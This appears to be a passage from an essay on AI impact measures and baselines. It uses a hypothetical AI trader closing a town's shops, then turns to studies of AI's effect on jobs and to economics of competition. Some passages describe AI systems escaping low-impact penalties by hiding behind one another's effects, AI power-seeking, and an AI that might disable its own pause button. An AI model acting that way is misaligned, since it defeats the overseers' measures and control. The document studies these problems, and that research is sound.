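At a decline of 4.2% a year, a site loses about 58% of its habitat in 20 years. A developer could therefore clear 10 hectares and make up for them by protecting about 17 hectares of existing habitat. If the real rate of decline were a fifth of that, the protection would save fewer than 3 hectares, but the scheme would still report no net loss.

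The same exaggeration would hide most of the trader's effect, even if all the data about the real town were accurate. Other causes actually close 12 shops in five years. If the designers assume five times as many, they expect 60 closures and 40 remaining sellers without the trader. The real town has 28 sellers, so the measured deviation is 12, which leaves out 48 of the 60 closures the trader caused.

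*437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline*, a post on the blog Pannell Discussions, notes that developers have an incentive to claim that a site would have degraded quickly. It suggests that regulators cap the assumed rate of degradation, perhaps using an uncleared site in the same region as a guide. For the trader, the equivalent guide would be similar towns without AI traders. These towns are useful comparisons early on, but they become rare as the technology spreads, and their shops may already be losing customers to AI traders elsewhere.

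Even a real, steep decline can also be a poor excuse for the harm an AI adds. The high street might be declining because several AI traders are competing for its customers, and each could then count the others' effects as part of its baseline.

### Ten traders that hide one another

Suppose ten AI traders, owned by ten companies, do what the single trader did before. Together they put 60 shops out of business in five years. They sell much the same goods, and any nine of them would win all the customers that the ten have now.

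If one trader had never existed, its customers would have gone to the other nine and the same 60 shops would have closed, so its deviation is 0. This is true of each of the ten traders, so their deviations add up to 0. The stepwise baseline gives the same answer, because the rivals would fill the gap if one trader skipped a month. A single company could also reach 0 by running ten copies of its own trader, unless its designers treated the copies as one agent.

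Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs can have a large impact together, even if no single one does. They also use this effect deliberately in an example where people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser, which no low-impact AI would agree to do alone. People ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. If the other were off, the laser would miss, so supplying a correct coordinate would have little impact. The laser hits the asteroid because both AIs supply correct coordinates.

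They suggest preventing unwanted combinations by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch for one particular problem. In the town, each trader could measure its impact as if the other nine had never started. If a single trader could take all the shops' customers, each deviation would be 60 and the total would be 600, although only 60 shops had closed. If it took at least five traders to close any shops, each deviation would be 0 again.

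The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a starker case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

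If any one trader could take all the shops' customers, Parfit's group is all ten traders. If it takes five, the shops survive when any six stay away. There are 210 such groups of six, and each trader belongs to 126 of them, so the definition doesn't identify which traders closed the shops. It also doesn't determine how much of the loss to assign to each trader, which a penalty has to do.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Under this rule, a trader's share is the number of closures it adds when the traders come to town one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If one trader is enough to close all 60 shops, the first to arrive adds 60 closures and the rest add none. Each trader comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its share is 6. If it takes five traders, the fifth to arrive adds all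 60, and each trader's share is again 6.

| What each trader's record compares | One trader is enough | At least five are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten traders with the other nine | 0 | 0 |
| This trader alone with no traders | 60 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 6 | 6 |

Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss, even when the traders differ. Suppose there are two traders. The larger alone would cause 40 shops to close, the smaller alone 30, and both together 60. The larger trader's share is the average of 40, if it arrives first, and 30, if it arrives second, which is 35. The smaller trader's share is 25. Under the inaction baseline, their shares would be 30 and 20, which leaves 10 of the 60 closures unassigned.

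This requires a great deal of forecasting. If the ten traders differ from one another, the designers must estimate what the town would be like under each of 1,024 possible combinations of traders. With 30 traders, they need more than a billion estimates. The inaction baseline requires only one imagined town per trader, which was already hard to estimate.

A trader's Shapley share may also differ from the number of shops that trader could save by stopping alone. If one of the ten left town, its share would fall from 6 to 0, but all 60 shops would still close, and the shares of the other nine would rise to about 6.7. The penalty can save the shops only if it applies to enough of the traders at once.

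### Jobs in the United States

Economists face similar difficulties when they try to measure how generative AI has affected employment, because the result for every indicator depends on the baseline they choose. They can compare the present with last month, with the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or with an estimate of today's economy without generative AI.

Young workers are the clearest example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), citing their later figures, reports that employment in this group fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 0.3% a month on average. Over the same period, employment of people the same age in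 the least exposed jobs rose by 10%.

One can estimate the world without generative AI by assuming that the exposed group would have grown as fast as its peers. For every 100 young workers in the group in 2022, there would then be 110 today. There are actually 89, which is 19% fewer and matches the shortfall Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in their August 2026 revision. In the 2025 version, they controlled for shocks to individual firms and estimated a shortfall of 16%.

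Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. The graduates' unemployment rate rose in June and then started to fall, as it does every year when new graduates look for work, so a comparison with the previous month mostly reflects the seasonal pattern. The rate was not unusually high compared with the four previous summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, the two groups that stand in for a world without AI. Fairlie and Wu say that choosing a base year is difficult, especially because the pandemic disrupted the job market.

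The share of income that goes to workers has fallen. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of US income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates labour's share differently, shows a fall from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Less than 1 percentage point of that 11-point fall came in the most recent of those quarters.

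Estimating how much AI has reduced workers' share of America's income requires an assumption about what the share would have been without AI. Scheid (2026) attributes the recent fall partly to companies' adoption of AI. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon says that the recent gains in productivity predate AI. GDN Online traces the longer decline to weaker unions and to factories moving overseas. An analyst who assumes that this decline would have continued would attribute little of the fall to AI, while one who thinks the share would have levelled off would attribute much more. An offset scheme makes the same kind of assumption about what would have happened to a forest without the scheme.

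Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI can't reliably replace an estimate of what would have happened without it. Each announcement implies that the workers would otherwise have kept their jobs, but the employer may not be telling the truth. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they are really making because of poor results or overhiring during the pandemic. A count of layoffs also misses people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, which puts those workers in the same position as the baker's assistant.

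| Indicator | Change from the previous period | Change from earlier years | Compared with an estimated world without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | About −0.3% a month on average | −11% since November 2022 | 19% lower |
| Unemployment among recent graduates | Up in June, then down | No unusual rise over the four previous summers | No significant rise relative to other groups |
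| Labour's share of output | −0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026 | −11.1 points since early 2000 | Disputed |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | Varies with announcements | All new, since employers had no generative AI to cite | Depends on whether employers' reasons are true |

### Disagreement about the world without generative AI

Frank and colleagues dispute that generative AI is causing the problems in exposed jobs. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation. People in highly exposed work, such as programmers, normally have a much lower risk than people in jobs like construction. That advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the risk in the most exposed jobs levelled off after its release.

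The shrinking advantage closely follows US interest rates, which began to rise eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Frank and colleagues leave interest rates out of their statistical model, exposure to AI appears to have a large effect after November 2022. When they include interest rates, the effect is no longer significant and explains less than 0.1% of the variation. An economist who used the summer of 2022 as the baseline and ignored interest rates would therefore attribute to AI a change that the central bank may have caused.

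Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for exposure to rising interest rates and still find a gap for young workers. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. They concede that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused, and they find no sign of widespread job losses.

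The two groups disagree partly because they measure different people. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data could miss a fall in hiring among the young. Frank and colleagues recognized this and also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this drop also began before ChatGPT.

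The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as mixed. Studies of Denmark and the United States find no clear link between AI and total employment, but other studies find losses in particular kinds of work. On one online platform, for example, writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within months of ChatGPT's release.

The date is also a problem. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models were improving before ChatGPT and have improved faster since, and that employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do later. No single day separates a world before AI from a world after it, so the second column in the table depends partly on an arbitrary choice of date.

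The third column depends on whether AI has affected the comparison group. Suppose there were 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs in 2022, and there are now 89 and 110. The total has hardly changed. If AI moved about 10 people from the first group to the second, each group would have had about 100 workers without it. The exposed group would then be about 11% smaller than in a world without AI, rather than the 19% found by comparing the two groups. But if AI also reduced hiring in the other jobs, both groups would have grown to more than 110 without it, and 19% would be too low.

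## Whose options do these measures count?

Even if the designers knew exactly what the town would be like without the trader, they would still have to decide whose options to compare in the two towns. The standard formulas measure the agent's options. Relative reachability (RR) takes a maximum over the trader's policies, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the trader's Q-values, so neither has a term for what the baker can do.

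The earlier calculations for the town counted closures only because they assumed that the trader could never reopen a closed shop (for RR) and had the goal of buying from every seller (for AUP). Suppose instead that the trader can afford to lease an empty bakery, hire staff and reopen it. It can then reach the states with an open bakery whether or not the baker has gone out of business, so her closure has an undiscounted RR of 0, even though she has spent her savings and can't reopen. As the trader gets richer, it can reverse more closures, so RR counts fewer of them as losses.

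Suppose the trader's auxiliary goals in AUP are to rent shop space, hire staff and sell bread. Its Q-values for these goals are 4, 5 and 6 if it does nothing, and 6, 6 and 9 if it puts the bakery out of business. A version of AUP that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0. The standard version gives 6/15, or 0.4, but this penalty comes from the trader's gains. It would be the same if the trader had reached those Q-values by building a better oven, with no harm to the baker.

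Changing the baseline doesn't help. If the trader could reopen the bakery from the starting state, the world without the trader, and the world without the trader's latest sale, the trader's loss is 0 against each.

An agent's options are a reasonable proxy for people's options when both need the same things, such as an unbroken vase. The proxy fails when their abilities differ. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can reach it but shorter agents can't. In a market, the agent's options and people's options can even move in opposite directions, because one seller often gains the customers another loses.

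### Turner and Holtman on power

Turner accepted part of this criticism in the comments on Vika's 2020 post. He wrote that some effects are too far from the agent to count as a loss of its options. If an AUP agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, the damage will never affect its optimal values.

He considered this a secondary problem. In his view, impact measures are meant to stop advanced AI from seeking power in catastrophic ways and to prevent smaller side effects such as broken vases. He thought the second goal was hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. He also thought that a clean solution to power-seeking wouldn't need to specify which things in the world matter to people. The simplest workable design would keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without directly accounting for anyone else's.

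Koen Holtman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that AI systems may have incentives to seek power. But he argued that these incentives become catastrophic mainly when parties with different goals interact, so he wanted models with at least two players. He was concerned more with what researchers need to understand the problem than with what the AI must model. In his work on keeping AI systems open to correction, he had to extend his model to define who controls the agent, although the agent's reward function didn't need that extension.

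In the town, Turner's approach would protect the sellers to the extent that the trader gains power by displacing them. A limit on the trader's cash or market share would slow the closures. But a trader that sells at cost could ruin the same shops while gaining little money. Ten traders could also split the gain and each stay under its limit. To find out whether a limit was working, the designers would have to measure what the sellers could still do, which supports Holtman's argument.

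### Counting other people's goals and plans

Klassen and colleagues put other agents' abilities directly into the measure. They work with planning problems in which a state is a list of facts, each true or false. One agent carries out a complete plan, and then another agent gets a turn. The plan has a goal side effect if the other agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. The planner minimizes a weighted count of these losses:

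score = Σ w(g, i), over every goal g that agent i has lost

The weight w can represent how important the goal is, or how likely agent i is to want to pursue it next. To preserve people's freedom to choose, designers can include goals they expect nobody to choose.

In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil. The direct route makes three of their goals unreachable by cutting a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well reduces the number of unreachable goals to one. Ordinary planning made at least one goal unreachable in five of the twelve test problems. The new method kept every goal reachable in four of those five and lost one goal in the truck problem. It took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, compared with about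 half a second for ordinary planning.

Suppose the designers list one goal for each seller, earning a living from their own shop, and give each goal a weight of 1. The trader's five-year plan then has 60 goal side effects, regardless of the trader's own bank balance. Klassen and colleagues use the starting-state baseline because only the agent's actions change anything in their planning problems. In the town, the score would therefore also include the 12 unrelated closures.

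Which losses count also depends on the goals the designers list. If the baker's listed goal is to earn any income, the closure doesn't count as a loss once she finds a job in a warehouse. Klassen and colleagues therefore also define a policy side effect, which occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal stops working. If the designers list her plan to earn an income by baking, the closure counts as a loss even though she has found other work.

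Klassen and colleagues' method has limits that matter for a market. It considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, and it doesn't cover agents that act at the same time. The researchers also warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list could do more damage to goals that aren't on it.

### Future tasks and borrowed rewards

A designer could adapt the future-task reward from Krakovna and colleagues in a similar way. In a world without chance events, the credit for each task is the agent's ability to complete it, V, in the actual world or in the baseline, whichever is smaller:

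credit = min(V(actual state), V(baseline state))

Suppose the task is to make a living by baking. If V measures what the trader could achieve, it might be 0.9 in both towns, so the trader gets full credit. If V measures what the baker could achieve, it might be 0.9 in the town without the trader and 0.2 in the real one, so the trader loses 0.7 of credit. If the baker would have retired anyway, her value is low in both towns and the trader loses nothing.

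Krakovna and colleagues assume that whoever performs the task does so optimally. This assumption could hide much of the loss. A baker with perfect foresight might have moved into wedding cakes a year before the trader arrived, but a real baker probably wouldn't have.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, drop that assumption. They add other agents' expected future rewards, calculated from the policies those agents already follow, to the acting agent's own reward. A "caring coefficient" sets how much the others count. In one experiment, two agents each need the only key to a factory. If the first agent ignores the other, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. With a coefficient just above 0.011, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's to −33.

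Competitors have fewer chances to help each other in this way at little loss to themselves, since the trader can't return the baker's customers without losing their business. In the main version of the method, the extra reward also arrives only when the agent finishes, so the trader, which never finishes, would never receive it. Alamdari and colleagues offer another version for agents that act at the same time, which adds a share of the others' rewards at every step.

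These methods need information about what other people want. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman estimate this by having the agent calculate the reward it would get in another agent's position. This requires the two to value some of the same things. A trader using this method might count the baker's lost profit but miss her wish to keep doing the work she trained for.

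Nayebi's extension of AUP averages the expected changes in a list of facts about the world, each scored between 0 and 1, without estimating anyone's abilities. His examples include whether the off switch can still work and whether the agent's values are unchanged. In the 2026 workshop version, other processes continue during the no-op, as they do in the ordinary stepwise baseline.

None of Nayebi's examples is a livelihood, but a designer could add an entry for each shop. With 100 shops and the two examples above, closing one shop would produce a deviation of 1/102. The formula would penalize opening a shop equally, because it counts every change. Nayebi also gives the low-impact term priority over the task reward, so a trader with shops on its list might have to give up almost any profit to avoid closing one.

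### Empowerment and human power

Empowerment measures people's options without listing their goals. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. Roughly, this is how much their choices can determine what happens. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

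Suppose a school leaver in the town can become a baker, a cobbler, a bookseller or a nurse. These four possible results give her an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the bakeries close and the trader opens a warehouse, she can become a warehouse worker instead of a baker, and her empowerment is still 2 bits. It stays the same because the measure counts how many results she can choose between, whatever they are. It would still be 2 bits if the trader replaced all four careers with four kinds of warehouse shift.

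The number also depends on how the designer describes the world. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded. Even high empowerment may be of little use to someone who doesn't understand their choices. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without saying what the buttons do. That person has enormous formal empowerment but isn't particularly empowered in practice.

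Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to count only what people could realistically achieve. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability V that a person would reach it, given what that person knows, the mistakes they tend to make and how others behave. The person's power is then:

W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, for example at 2, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If each choice instead led to a coin toss between two different outcomes, the person could reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the squared probabilities add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0, so the person would have 0 bits of power. By this measure, a seller who exchanges a secure shop for a precarious one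 loses power even if she stays in business.

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI should try to increase a measure of human power, but not maximize it. They tested this with a robot in a grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

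This objective has no baseline. The AI's reward at every step depends on the level of human power, so a lost option lowers the reward for as long as it is missing. However, Heitzig and Potham require the measure to treat all goals alike, so a new option can replace a lost one, as in the school leaver's case. They also acknowledge that their AI might shift power between people, or disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was greatly empowering people. Their experiment included only one person, so it didn't test trade-offs between people.

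### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to the town's, in which an AI assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues goals in the same space. In the town, the user could be a shopper whose AI finds the cheapest bread, and the bystander the baker.

Yang and colleagues measure how strongly the bystander's actions influence the state three steps later. They add this up over an episode, with later steps discounted, and compare the total with what it would have been under a reference assistant:

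disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

They generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each row of the table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
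|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had harming the bystander as a goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant already accounted for random movements when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop them.

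They argue that RR and AUP can miss this kind of harm. A state may remain reachable because other agents bring it about, even though the bystander can no longer influence it. For example, after the baker closes, everyone in town can still get bread, but she no longer has any say in how it is made or sold.

Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant that repeatedly helps the user at a bystander's expense disempowers the bystander once the combined losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other actions. This applies even when the losses build up slowly. Suppose a shopping assistant diverts 2,000 sales from a bakery, and each lost sale reduces the baker's empowerment by 0.0005 units. Her total loss is 1 unit, so the assistant has disempowered her unless it gives her at least that much in other ways.

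The baseline still matters in this person-centered measure. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In some layouts the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so the trained assistant's neglect counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant would have caused no loss.

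As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally but note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize.

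### Adding up across people

The trader affects hundreds of people, and the total depends on how the designer combines their gains and losses. Alamdari and colleagues compare several rules in an example where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for other agents. If the agent maximizes the sum of the others' expected rewards, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the worst case, it shortens the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it loses reward for making anyone worse off and gets no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one agent.

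The same rules give very different results in the town. Suppose there are 500 buyers besides the 100 sellers, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well each person can pursue their own goals. Every seller starts at 50 and falls to 10 when the trader closes their shop. Each closure also raises every buyer's score by 0.1 through lower prices. The table compares the town with a world without the trader and leaves out the unrelated closures.

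| Rule | After the first closure | After all 60 closures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of everyone's changes | +10 | +600 |
| Losses only | −40 | −2,400 |
| Score of the worst-off person, if the poorest buyer starts at 8 | +0.1 | +2 |
| Score of the worst-off person, if the poorest buyer starts at 30 | −20 | −20 |

With the sum, the buyers' combined gain of 50 outweighs the seller's loss of 40, so the measure shows a net gain of 10. A trader with this measure would have a reason to close more shops, because each closure would add to the apparent benefit. Each buyer's gain could be too small to notice, since with 5,000 buyers a gain of just over 0.008 each would outweigh the seller's loss.

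The worst-off person's score hides the loss in a different way. If someone in town is already worse off than a ruined seller, the closures don't lower the minimum. Otherwise, the first closure lowers it by 20, but the other 59 don't lower it further because those sellers fall to the same level. This rule might protect the first seller, but it doesn't count how many others follow.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests, as a compromise, giving larger weights to people with lower expected rewards. A designer could choose weights that make the seller's loss of 40 outweigh the buyers' gain of 50. But the right weights would depend on the number of buyers, so weights that protect a seller in a village might not protect one in a city.

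Heitzig and Potham's rule has the same difficulty despite a safeguard for people with few options. If everyone can reach their goals with certainty, the rule in effect adds up −1/k for each person, where k is the number of goals that person can choose between. Taking someone from two options to one lowers the total by 0.5, and no increase for one other person who already has at least two options can offset that.

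Many small gains can still outweigh one large loss. Suppose lower prices give each buyer 11 options instead of 10. Each buyer then adds 1/10 − 1/11, or about 0.009, so 56 buyers outweigh the loss to a seller who goes from two options to one. Heitzig and Potham let designers make the rule more averse to inequality by replacing 1/k with a higher power, such as 1/k³. It would then take about 3,500 buyers, still far fewer than the customers of a large online store.

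Only the count of losses prevents buyers' gains from hiding the seller's loss, and only if the designer discards gains before adding up people's scores. Alamdari and colleagues allow a single value function to represent a whole group. If the designer gave the trader one function for the entire town, its value would rise by 10 after the first closure and the measure would record no loss. Gains can also hide losses within one person's score, since cheaper groceries partly make up for the baker's lost income. To prevent this, the designer would have to score her livelihood separately from her purchases.

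Adding people's scores also requires a common scale, and Alamdari and colleagues note that agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Heitzig and Potham address this by using probabilities of reaching goals, which lie between 0 and 1. But a probability doesn't show how much a goal matters, so without further weights, a chance to buy a cheaper loaf counts as much as the same chance to earn a living by baking bread.

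## Can a measure tell ordinary trade from gradual erosion?

A measure that counts the baker's options correctly will record a loss when her bakery closes. Whether it should penalize the trader for that loss is a separate question, because people often lose business to competitors and most societies accept this.

### Why losers in fair competition have no claim

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. He thinks society is better off if the prospect of disappointing others doesn't deter people from trying, so the losers have no legal or moral right to protection. Society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. The AI trader used none of these to win the baker's customers, so by Mill's standard she has no claim against it.

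Mill calls trade a social act, which society is entitled to regulate, so his case for free trade doesn't rest on the trader's freedom. He says restrictions on trade are wrong only because they don't achieve their purpose. He argues that goods are cheaper and better when sellers are free to compete, as long as buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. Customers can still choose among 99 independent sellers after the first shop in town closes, but once the last one closes they have only the trader and are no longer free to go elsewhere, as Mill's argument requires.

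### Harm through prices and direct harm

Economists have a more exact reason to leave ordinary trade unpenalized. An externality is an effect on people who took no part in a decision. A technological externality harms them directly. If smoke from the trader's depot spoils a tenth of the baker's bread, the town loses the full value of that bread. A pecuniary externality reaches people only through prices. If the trader sells cheap bread, the baker has to lower her price, but her customers save what she loses on each loaf.

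Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, showed that price effects don't make a competitive market inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no change could help someone without hurting someone else. His result assumes that markets are complete, meaning people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against any future event. It also assumes no buyer or seller is big enough to set prices.

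Suppose the town's bakers sell 1,000 loaves a week at $4 each. Each time the price falls by a cent, customers buy two more loaves and the bakers bake two fewer. The trader supplies the difference and makes no profit on it.

| New price | Loaves from bakers | Loaves from the trader | Buyers gain | Bakers lose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 998 | 4 | $10.01 | $9.99 | $0.02 |
| $3.00 | 800 | 400 | $1,100 | $900 | $200 |

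At $3.99, the bakers receive $9.98 less for the 998 loaves they still sell, and their customers save the same amount. The bakers lose only another cent on the two loaves they stop baking, because those loaves barely covered their costs. Customers gain another three cents on the four loaves they buy from the trader, so the town as a whole gains two cents. At $3, by the same calculation, the town gains $200 a week, although its bakers are $900 a week poorer.

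An impact measure that counts closures misses this distinction. A bakery ruined by smoke and a bakery ruined by cheap bread each add 1 to the deviation, whichever baseline the designer uses. The designer could penalize the smoke and exempt anything that works through prices. But the trader affected the 60 sellers only by winning their customers, so with this exemption the measure would count none of their closures. The exemption would be justified only if the gains and losses in the town cancel.

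### When the gains and losses don't cancel

The baker could not have bought insurance against the arrival of an AI trader. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, point out that nobody insures people's earning abilities or businesses' profits. They give a numerical example of what can go wrong as a result.

Two groups of producers make different goods, and everyone wants some of both. There are two equally likely futures. Each producer decides in advance how much to prepare for each future, and they all trade once they know which has arrived. Producers in one group can make up to 2 units in the first future or 1 in the second, while those in the other can make up to 1 in the first or 2 in the second. If every producer does what is best for themselves, each producer's expected utility is 1.2091. If they all prepared a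 little more for the future in which they are more productive, it would be 1.2106. The gain is only about 0.1%, but no producer can get it alone, because one producer's output is too small to change prices.

People are too cautious in that example, but they take too much risk in a second one, where Lee and Zeckhauser use different numbers. When insurance markets are missing, the trader's price effects could therefore be a real loss to the town, but the missing markets don't prove that too many shops are closing.

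Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, prove a more general result. In their model, people's well-being and firms' profits depend partly on things that no individual controls, such as the level of pollution or the average quality of the goods on sale. They ask what a small new tax would do if the government compensated everyone for its effects:

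net benefit of a small tax = Π − B

Π is the change in firms' profits caused by changes in these shared conditions. B is the extra money households would need to stay as well off under the new conditions. Ordinary price effects don't appear in the formula because they already cancel out. If the shared conditions don't change, the net benefit is zero and the tax can't improve on the market.

Prices often change the shared conditions, however. Suppose customers can't judge a loaf before they buy it and know only the average quality in town. If low prices drive out the most careful bakers, the average falls for everyone. Although this effect comes through prices, it resembles pollution in that no baker or customer takes it into account when agreeing on a price. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, which in practice is true everywhere,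 some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. They admit that finding it would be much harder in a real economy, with many such problems at once, than in their models.

Beraja and Zorzi (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to automation in *Inefficient Automation*. They consider displaced workers who need time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on until then. Firms ignore that automation lowers these workers' incomes when the workers are least able to borrow. Beraja and Zorzi find that firms therefore automate too much, and that a government would want to slow automation for efficiency, not only fairness. An earlier version, *Inefficient Automation* (2022), states explicitly that these price effects do not cancel out.

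Suppose the closure of the town's bakery costs the baker $30,000 a year and saves 500 customers $60 each. The loss and the savings are equal in dollars. But the baker may lose her home while she retrains, and none of her customers gains anything comparable from an extra $60.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a loss that falls on the firms as well. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces spending on its whole industry. It keeps all of the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. The share of its tasks that each firm automates, and the share that would give all the firms together the highest profits, are:

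each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is what a firm saves by automating one task, ℓ is the spending that the industry loses as a result, and N is the number of firms. The constant k describes how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm automates more of them.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so ℓ is $35. With ten firms and k at $100, each firm counts only $3.50 of that loss and automates 66.5% of its tasks. Automation then adds about $1.16 per task to its profits. If every firm had stopped at 35%, automation would have added about $6.13.

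All the firms can see this coming, but each still earns more by automating 66.5% whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would correct the problem if it equaled the part of the loss that the firm ignores, which is $31.50 in this example. Their basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products, though they find that relaxing these assumptions doesn't remove the effect.

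### A railway that no passenger chose to close

Mill treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that the result is at least acceptable to that person. The economist Alfred Kahn described a case in which this evidence is misleading. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that in the 1950s a passenger railway was the only all-weather way to reach Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

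Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions. Each traveler decided only how to make one trip, while the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. When the market adds up a hundred consumers' small choices, the result can be a large choice that the same people might have voted against if asked.

Suppose that 5,000 residents each valued having a train to fall back on at $20 a year, or $100,000 in total, and that the line lost $60,000 a year. Keeping it would have been worthwhile. But residents paid for the railway only by buying tickets, so someone who took the bus in good weather and counted on the train in a snowstorm paid nothing to keep it available. She had no way to pay for that availability, so this is another missing market.

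The passengers' dismay doesn't prove that the line was worth keeping, since people may regret losing something they would not have paid to save. Kahn's argument shows only that their purchases can't tell us whether it was. Likewise, customers in the town who buy the trader's bread show that they prefer it at that price on that day, but not how much they value having a baker nearby next year.

Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) extended the idea to farmland loss, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. Odum argued that avoiding such cumulative effects requires looking at the whole system, not just its parts.

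### When the economy no longer needs people

The losses so far are economic, and a town could in principle make up for them with money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that would also weaken people's ability to demand such compensation.

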